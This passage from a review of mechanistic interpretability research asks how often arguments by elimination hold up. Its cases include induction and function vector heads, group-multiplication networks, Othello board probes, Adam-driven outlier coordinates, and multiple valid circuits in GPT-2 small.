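This is good evidence that function vector heads matter for few-shot learning, but weaker evidence that induction heads don't. Ablating induction heads while sparing function vector heads leaves intact the components most likely to compensate for the loss. The two scores also measure different things. The function vector score selects heads that raise the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, so it isn't surprising that few-shot accuracy depends on them, even though Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing. The induction score selects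 heads by where they attend on random tokens and doesn't measure whether they copy. Olsson and colleagues had found a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes but lower the logit of the token they attend to, so some of the "induction heads" in the comparison might not meet the original definition.

The term "function vector head" also describes a head's effect rather than the operation it performs. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the function vector heads of three Pythia models into "writers" and suppressive "cancellers".

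The main result also holds in newer models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained models at the 3-billion-parameter scale normally, by repeatedly duplicating layers during training, and by running one block of layers twice. In all three cases, few-shot performance depended more on function vector heads, while the loss measure depended more on induction heads. The models with duplicated or repeated layers relied more on induction heads than the normal one did, so the balance between the two kinds of head depends on how a model gets its depth as well as on its size.

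Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text. In the normal model, removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, even late in the text. But this damage stopped growing after the early tokens, so most of it cancels in the loss difference L₅₀ − L₅₀₀. A large effect on this difference means that a head contributes to the improvement between the two positions, not that it matters most for predicting later tokens.

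### Does few-shot learning need copying first?

Induction heads might still be necessary during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to improve. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had behaved like induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models learn induction first and then replace it with a more effective mechanism. They also consider whether the function vector heads implement both mechanisms, and whether their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied.

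Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether in-context learning depends on induction heads by training a 1-billion-parameter model so that learning induction would do little to reduce its loss. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. In an ordinary model trained on the same text, 12 of the 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80%, compared with one in the altered model.

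| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained not to copy |
|---|---|---|
| 34 tasks such as naming capitals | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Choosing the first of three words in the prompt | 94.9% | 19.1% |

The model that hardly copied was about as good as the ordinary model at tasks that require a new answer, and better when the answer wasn't among the examples. It was much worse at most tasks whose answer was in the prompt. Excluding the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the difference. The model that hardly copied still developed function vector heads, and its few-shot learning still depended on them.

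The training method also made the altered model's score on the loss measure get worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that induction couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly, and the two models didn't differ significantly. The abrupt rise that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mostly from the model learning to copy.

The experiment didn't eliminate induction completely, and each main result comes from a single training run. Accuracy was low on many tasks, averaging 4% to 6% for translation. A stricter version that excluded 52.5% of tokens did worse overall than the ordinary model, averaging 12.8% when the right answer was kept out of the examples. However, that version may also have lost useful material unrelated to copying. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that few-shot learning as a whole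 depends on the sudden formation of induction heads.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention by adding repeated strings of random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They used the same amount of computing for each version. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance didn't consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of short tasks such as choosing or capitalising words.

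However, removing the strongest induction heads in each layer reduced performance on those tasks. For the models trained on ordinary text, the relative losses were 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5%, from the smallest model to the largest. Removing random heads instead changed performance by +17.0%, −4.2% and −4.0%. This appears to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Sabry and Belz chose the heads by induction score alone, so they may have removed function vector heads too. Many of the tasks have their answer in the prompt, and performance on those fell most when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying.

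### Which premise failed?

The original conclusion holds for small attention-only models when in-context learning is measured by loss, mainly because of the ablations. In models with MLPs, attention heads aren't the only possible source of the improvement, since MLPs can transform what the heads bring in. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head harms copying about as much as removing the head, or more. This doesn't show that the MLP performs induction, because removing an MLP can do damage for unrelated reasons, but it does mean that researchers can't exclude MLPs as a possible source.

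For few-shot learning in larger models, two premises fail. Many tasks don't require the model to copy anything, and the list of candidates omitted function vector heads. Studying the abrupt change early in training would probably not have revealed these heads, because they develop much later. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanisms behind the score could change after that point even if the score stayed constant. They also never applied the argument by elimination to large models. Their case for large models depended on extrapolating from small ones, which seems to have been wrong for few-shot learning.

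Induction heads remain a well-supported explanation of how models repeat earlier text, and this repetition accounts for much of the fall in loss. The broader proposal in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, that similar heads match and complete abstract patterns, is harder to judge. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* cites earlier work in which heads that perform induction on abstract symbols largely overlapped with function vector heads, with a correlation of 0.82.

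It then tests the connection by removing seven of these symbolic heads after inserting a function vector. Accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB patterns but fell from 86% to 65% on ABA patterns. The vector therefore seems to replace what the heads normally supply for ABB, but only part of what they supply for ABA. If this holds for more tasks and models, some function vector heads may perform an abstract form of induction, even if they no longer copy random tokens and so don't count as induction heads under the original definition.

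## Which other conclusions reached by ruling out rivals were overturned, and which were confirmed?

Later work at least partly overturned conclusions about how small networks combine the elements of a mathematical group and how a game-playing model stores the board. A third conclusion, that the training algorithm makes some coordinates of the residual stream special, held up under a direct test. It concerns a cause in training rather than a component's role, but the argument for it is the closest of the three to strict elimination.

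### Groups and cosets

There are six ways to rearrange a row of three cards, counting the one that leaves them as they are. Doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the six, and each has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group, and call combining two of them multiplication.

Two of the six rearrangements, doing nothing and swapping the last two cards, leave the first card in place. These two form a smaller group, called a subgroup. If you follow each of them with the same extra step, such as swapping positions 1 and 2, you get the two rearrangements that move the first card to position 2. This pair is a coset of the subgroup. Another pair moves the first card to position 3, so the cosets sort all six rearrangements by where the first card goes. Doing the extra step first instead of last gives different cosets, which sort the rearrangements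 by which card ends up in position 1.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to multiply the elements of several groups. Their main example was the group of all 120 rearrangements of five cards. Given two rearrangements a and b, the network has to name ab, which here means a followed by b. It isn't a transformer and has just one hidden layer, with 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

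ReLU(L(a) + R(b))

The network trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and learned to answer the rest correctly.

### Did the network multiply matrices?

A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The rearrangements of five cards have a "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, and a "sign" representation, which uses 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

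1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which step 3 produces when c = ab, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

The researchers had four lines of evidence. Traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The network's input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number these two representations need. They could also recover the entries of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer almost perfectly. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

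Part of this was a sound argument by elimination. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that a purely linear network can't do this kind of task, and the hidden layer is the only nonlinear part of the network, so it must do the essential work. The architecture doesn't determine what that work is, though. Chughtai and colleagues found ρ(a) and ρ(b) going in and ρ(ab) coming out, and concluded that the layer multiplied the matrices. They worked out the multiplication only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then

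|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value. For the standard representation, they had no such account of how the neurons did it.

### The same evidence from a different mechanism

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that L(a) and R(b) took only a few distinct values and were nearly constant within the cosets of some subgroup.

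Suppose a neuron helps to determine whether ab moves the first card to position 5. This happens exactly when a sends the card to some position k and b moves whatever is in position k to position 5. The neuron can test for a match by giving the five positions different values:

| Position | L, if a sends the first card there | R, if b moves that position's card to position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
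| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

L + R is zero only when the two positions match. The ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, ab doesn't put the first card in position 5, and the output weights favour answers that don't put it there either. Together, the 25 combinations of card and position identify the whole rearrangement. In this account, the network itself finds the answer by elimination.

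Stander and colleagues went through the evidence for matrix multiplication and found that most of it fitted cosets equally well. The logits show why. In the standard representation, the trace of ρ(g) is the number of cards that g leaves in place, minus one. The element abc⁻¹ means doing a, then b, then undoing c, and it leaves a card in place exactly when ab and c send that card to the same position. Each choice of a card and a position defines a coset, so

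trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) = (number of these cosets containing both ab and c) − 1

A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce the same logits, up to a constant, as one that multiplied matrices. The ablations don't distinguish the two accounts either, because both involve the same parts of the weights. Stander and colleagues couldn't replicate the remaining evidence. Except for the sign representation, they found no table of matrices in the weights and no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices.

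They also found that, across 228 networks trained on five or six cards, more than 99% of neurons varied less within cosets than overall, most by a factor of over a million. In 126 of the 128 five-card networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern did not affect accuracy. They then altered the networks in ways that should do damage only if the coset account was right, and attributed their confidence to these experiments.

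### Both accounts were partly right

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated those experiments on networks that can't use cosets. Their networks added numbers modulo 53, which means that the count returns to 0 after 52. This is also a group, but because 53 is prime it has no subgroups except 0 alone and the whole group, so its cosets are of no help. The results followed the same pattern:

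| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both L and R | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% | 0% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues had also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. The loss fell, and they thought matrix multiplication couldn't explain this. But the loss also fell in the networks that add modulo 53. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the contributions of x cancel when the neurons are added up, the replacement roughly doubles the logits. This makes any network that is nearly always right more confident. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it because networks that work differently also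 pass.

Wu and colleagues found that the earlier observations were both correct as descriptions of single neurons. Each neuron uses one representation, and L and R are each nearly constant within cosets. Neither account explained how the neurons work together. The missing piece was a set of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation this is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and ρ(g) shuffles them just as g shuffles the cards. For each pair of these vectors, u and v, the network has a neuron that computes

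ReLU(uᵀρ(a)w − wᵀρ(b)v)

where w is a fixed vector shared by all 25 neurons. The neuron's output weight for answer c is −uᵀρ(c)v. When the contributions are added up, the total depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. So the network does use the entries of the matrices, but each neuron only compares one number computed from a with one computed from b.

This also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100, and the hidden layer has only 128.

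The new account is also incomplete. Wu and colleagues tried to turn each explanation into a proof of a network's accuracy. Their own explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the coset explanation yielded no guarantee for any of them. All 100 networks fitted both of the earlier observations, yet Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half. They add that failing to obtain a guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have used bounds that were too cautious.

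Viewed as an argument by elimination, Chughtai and colleagues' reasoning had a false first premise, that the network can't give the right answer unless something in it multiplies matrices. They didn't list other algorithms and rule them out, so here they were inferring the only explanation anyone had proposed. Stander and colleagues then reasoned similarly about cosets, although they had a rival explanation to compare with theirs.

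Theory now supports part of what all three groups observed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single representation (together with its complex conjugate), with coefficient matrices of the simple form that Wu and colleagues had reported. The proof assumes x² in place of the ReLU and training on every pair, so it doesn't fully cover the original networks. The matrix account is also still in use. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to multiplication modulo 165, where some numbers have no inverse. The evidence includes logits that match traces and input weights that concentrate on a few frequencies. Measurements like these show which quantities the network uses, but the dispute over card rearrangements shows that they may not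 determine how the network combines them.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs and capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but it almost always predicted legal moves.

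Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which add a hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong. They then used the nonlinear probes to edit the activations as if a disc had changed colour, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

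Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Adding or subtracting the probes' directions changed the model's moves about as effectively as the earlier edits made with nonlinear probes.

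These labels suit the task better. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so it can use one procedure for both colours if it represents discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

A short calculation shows why the original linear probes had to fail. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal. If the model stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe for black can compute only

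αm + βt + γ

and this has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases are m = t = 1 and m = t = −1. Adding their scores gives 2γ, so γ must be positive. In the two white cases m and t have opposite signs, and adding those scores also gives 2γ, so γ must be negative. No choice of α, β and γ works. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so it can recover the colour from two pieces of information that are each stored linearly.

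Li and colleagues were choosing between two forms the representation might take, rather than between components, and the failure of the linear probes seemed to exclude the linear form. A linear probe for black and white does fail, which supports the conclusion that the model doesn't store colour linearly, but not the broader conclusion that it doesn't store the board linearly. The researchers had considered the linear form from the start, but they ruled it out after testing only one way of describing the board.

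The editing experiments showed that the activations the nonlinear probe reads affect the model's moves. That is true under either explanation, so the experiments couldn't have revealed the mistake.

### Why some coordinates are special

In principle, none of the coordinates of the residual stream (the individual numbers in it) should matter more than the others. A researcher could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from the stream and write to it, and get a model with the same outputs but completely different coordinates. Nothing seems to make training produce one set of coordinates rather than another.

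However, trained transformers do have special coordinates. Tim Dettmers had reported a few with values up to 20 times as large as any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found the same in a 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values.

To measure the effect they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For a list of numbers that average zero, it is

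(average of x⁴) / (average of x²)²

If the model has no preferred coordinates, its activation values should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. For comparison, a made-up list with one value of 20 and 1,279 values of 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of about 73. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations.

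So something in the model or its training was treating the coordinates differently. Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates.

The first was layer normalisation. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single learned scale instead of one for each coordinate:

α·x / √(average of x²)

This has the same effect no matter how the space is rotated. The model performed just as well, and the extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced.

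Numerical precision was another candidate cause. Computers round numbers, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated a trained model's weights, and its loss barely changed. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream's coordinates and those used inside the layers. It learned as well as the original. The stream now had a kurtosis of about 3, but the activations still had extreme values in the coordinates the layers used. When every layer had a different rotation, the effect almost disappeared. They took this as strong evidence that rounding wasn't the cause.

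That left Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the model's weights during training. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, if the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam changes only one coordinate, and the step points in a different direction.

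This was elimination in nearly the strict sense, though Elhage and colleagues called the conclusion provisional. Adam was the strongest remaining operation they knew of, and they thought an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

A later experiment tested Adam directly. The researchers trained the same tiny transformer, with 12 million parameters, on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. They ran both until the loss was the same, which took gradient descent about 16 times as many steps. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell curve's value with Adam, but stayed at about the bell curve's value throughout training with gradient descent.

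### Was Adam the only cause?

Adam alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce effects of this size. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues compared several kinds of normalisation in models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Extreme values appeared with all of them, including one with no learned parameters, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' findings. But when they replaced the usual normalisation layers with other methods of keeping training stable, kurtosis fell by up to four orders of magnitude in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, though it still rose slightly during training. The new design learned as quickly as the standard one.

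This is consistent with the original experiment. Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with another form of normalisation, so they ruled out only layer normalisation's dependence on particular coordinates as the cause. Normalisation could still contribute in a way that treats all coordinates alike, perhaps by allowing an imbalance that Adam starts to grow. He, Noci and colleagues changed several things at once, so their comparison doesn't isolate what the normalisation layers contribute. They also report that optimisers which don't scale each coordinate separately greatly reduce the effect, which strengthens the evidence that Adam contributes to it.

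Extreme values matter in practice because they make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision. He and colleagues found that rounding weights and activations to eight bits raised perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4 in a 125-million-parameter model with the standard design, trained with Adam. With their design and a different optimiser, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87.

The finding about Adam also applies only to fixed coordinates. In a 2026 post, Guda describes directions that are special because of their relation to the token the model is about to predict. Guda took that token's output vector as a reference and ranked the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them. Scrambling the top few while the model was writing changed its text at the first or second token on average, whereas scrambling 12 random directions took about 23 tokens to have a visible effect.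 Some of this difference is expected, since directions with more variation carry more of what distinguishes one prompt from another. But if these directions are special, that would have to come from what the model computes, and changing the optimiser wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### What separated the failures from the success?

Further tests of the same kind would not have corrected either of the failed conclusions. Any linear probe that Li and colleagues trained for black and white would have failed, and measuring the logits more precisely would not have helped Chughtai and colleagues distinguish matrices from cosets. In both cases, progress came when someone thought of an alternative no one had considered, as with function vector heads and in-context learning.

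Researchers could replace Adam, the suspected cause, and leave the rest of the model as it was. They also knew in advance what kurtosis to expect if Adam was responsible. Researchers have no comparable way to remove matrix multiplication from a trained network without changing its other operations. Stander and colleagues also had specific predictions when they altered their networks to test for cosets, but networks that couldn't be using cosets gave the same results.

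The conclusion about Adam was also less detailed. It identified the optimiser as the cause but didn't explain how dividing the steps leads to a few enormous coordinates, which is still unclear. Chughtai and colleagues were right about where the computation happens and which quantities it involves, but wrong about the operation. Semmelweis, similarly, was wrong only about which substance was on the students' hands. If this pattern is general, elimination is more reliable for finding where a cause lies than for describing what it does, so it is less reliable for establishing a component's role.

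Elhage and colleagues' caution was useful, though it didn't make their conclusion true. They said what they hadn't ruled out and presented the Adam optimizer as a suspected cause, which left an obvious experiment for others to run. These three cases are too few to estimate how often elimination succeeds, especially since we know about them mainly because someone went back to check.

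## Can several different components or circuits all be the right answer?

Some competing explanations keep passing every test, unlike the two early accounts of card rearrangements. This can happen because the model is redundant, as when heads 9.6 and 9.9 both copy Mary's name. In that case "this component does it" is still true, but "nothing else does this" is false. It can also happen because the method is ambiguous, meaning that its tests can't tell a correct description from an incorrect one, which puts both claims in doubt.

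### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could search for explanations exhaustively. Each had two inputs, A and B, and two hidden layers of two to five neurons. The networks learned logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The researchers searched in two ways:

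- **Circuit first.** They ran each possible circuit on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then listed every way of labelling a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They listed ways of building the function from simpler gates, then looked for neurons that could hold each intermediate result. A match counted only if copying those neurons' activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

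One XOR network with six hidden neurons contained 85 working circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The researchers searched this network for only two algorithms and found both, in a total of 159 places. Across a larger set of networks, the averages were 52 circuits, 2,270 interpretations per circuit and 2.7 algorithms per network. Increasing the layer size from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

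These totals include redundant descriptions as well as real alternatives. In another XOR network, four of the 56 possible formulas fitted, but they form two pairs that are equivalent by De Morgan's law. Under one formula, a certain neuron is on for "not (A and B)", and under its partner, the same neuron is off for "A and B". These seem too similar to count as different algorithms.

Many of the interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. In one circuit, the output neuron reads from two others, P and Q, and the researchers could label it either "not P" or "Q and not P". The labels differ only when P and Q are both off, and no input to the network produces that combination. The ambiguity comes from the method, because the test never includes the case that would distinguish the two labels.

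The same network also seems to contain real redundancy. The simplest formula needs a neuron for "A or B", and either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could compute it. Someone who found one of them would be wrong to conclude that nothing else in the network computes "A or B".

Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations for each function, though the decline levelled off after four functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers, which had only ten neurons including the output, and found 3,209 working circuits. This suggests that a more realistic task doesn't remove the problem, but the part they searched was tiny.

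### Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that this preference can't always produce a unique answer. The proof uses the OR network from the discussion of activation patching, in which either of two routes, A and B, can carry the input to the output. Circuits containing only A, only B or both all score perfectly when run on their own.

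Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the circuit that includes both routes, even though only that circuit describes the network completely. A and B remain tied, and no general preference can break the tie, because swapping the two routes leaves the network unchanged.

Intervening on single components does distinguish the circuits. Suppose the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1. The network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both routes remains. If at least one explanation on the list is exactly right, adding interventions can only shorten the list. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and the paper describes finding them as an open problem.

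*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where the data are too limited to choose between explanations, as when many different probes fit the same activations. Restricting the kinds of explanation considered helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. The paper also points out that a component's effect on the output has a definite, measurable value, but the question of where a mechanism resides may have no unique answer.

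### Would a random network give the same result?

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the thousands of places it had tested. An interpretability method can similarly find a mechanism in a network that has none.

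To check for this, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If b of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes trained to detect whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes trained to identify parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at BERT's middle layers. Random layers pass on a lot of information about the words they receive, so a successful probe may reveal little about what the model learned. In an argument by elimination,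 a successful probe is therefore weak evidence for the favoured component and an equally weak reason to keep considering a rival.

A random-network control can't detect redundancy. If a trained model has two routes that both copy Mary's name, each should easily outperform its randomised counterpart. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic function. These explanations aren't necessarily false positives like the dead salmon's apparent brain activity, because the networks did compute the function.

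### Twenty circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (May 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small has many circuits for indirect object identification that have very little in common. They treated the model as a graph whose edges connect heads and MLP layers, and used an optimiser to find a small set of edges that could do the task with every other edge set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

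Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges that either used. The circuits from 20 searches averaged 99.6% accuracy and together used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. The researchers found pairs with overlaps of 4% to 11% on all nine tasks, and a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, although the circuits there were less accurate.

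The overlap looks larger when counted by component. The two circuits shared 64% of their heads and MLP layers, so they mostly connected the same components differently. Removing the penalty for reuse also raised the overlap, with pairs of circuits sharing 18% to 26% of their edges. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when circuits only had to prefer the right name and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token.

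Counting edges also ignores how much they differ in importance. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits did the task with over 90% accuracy on their own, and just three of them reached 86.7%. Those three form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 is a surprising component to find in the three-edge circuit because it is a negative name mover, which normally lowers Mary's score. A likely explanation is that the test cuts off the information the head uses to decide where to attend, so the head attends equally to every position and lowers the score of each word it sees. John appears twice and Mary once, so John's score falls further. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer without copying Mary's name, using a method the intact model doesn't use.

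Setting every edge outside a circuit to zero damages the model drastically. Success under those conditions shows what the circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact model. This is a reason to doubt one of Chen and colleagues' main conclusions, that their circuits differ from backup heads because the circuits are already active in normal operation, whereas backup heads respond to damage.

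They also found that removing one of the two nearly separate circuits from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though 93% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. The remaining circuit therefore doesn't maintain performance on the task, perhaps because the few edges the two circuits share are essential to both.

Removing edges one at a time would also have missed the three-edge path. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. It isn't obvious why, because the edges form a single chain, and cutting it in one place should do about as much damage as cutting it in two. The three edges aren't indispensable, either. When the researchers excluded them and searched separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, they still found small circuits that worked well.

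### Does superposition make multiple circuits inevitable?

Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits follow from superposition, because the contributions of many components add up in the same limited space. GPT-2 small's graph has about 32,000 edges, so the number of possible circuits with 1,000 edges has more than 1,900 digits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, different sets of edges can have nearly the same total effect. If there are more sets than distinguishable totals, at least two sets must have the same total. The researchers prove that, with enough sets, some pair with the same total will also have few edges in common.

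The proof leaves out layer normalisation and treats the effects of edges as additive, at least locally. A more serious weakness is that the counting step shows that two circuits agree with each other, but not that either agrees with the full model. To show agreement with the full model, the proof assumes that removing the other edges barely changes the logits, which is much of what it was meant to establish. The argument makes it plausible that large models have many interchangeable circuits, but the experiments are better evidence.

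### Many circuits, one computation?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. The researchers gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from common to rarer, except in a mixed control condition. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per model in each of the five conditions, producing 75 circuits.

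Their search method, ACDC, is an automated argument by elimination. It goes through the edges one at a time, discards those whose removal barely changes the model's predictions, and credits the task to the edges that remain. If either of two edges can replace the other, ACDC can discard the one it tests first and must then keep the other, so the circuit it finds can depend on the order of testing. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC considered the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, 174 appeared in all of them.

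Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for different frequency bands had different edges, but so did circuits for the same band:

| Model | Average overlap, same band | Average overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% |

The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band were specialised for it. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved. Accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. Edges that appeared in most of the conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Swapping activations between bands also gave no sign that the models processed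 common and rare words differently.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required answering from memory. Ablations had already shown that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the analysis behind the main result detected the difference. This makes the main result fairly convincing for the copying task. The researchers didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or in directions inside a component, so they can't rule it out.

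They also found that the usual way of running a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. Many researchers keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search discarded. This raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A claim that the discarded edges don't matter can therefore pass a test in which many of them are still active.

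### Different analysts, different circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) challenged the view that different circuits are versions of one mechanism. European law requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. The preregistered study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. It combined published options for seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met a preset threshold.

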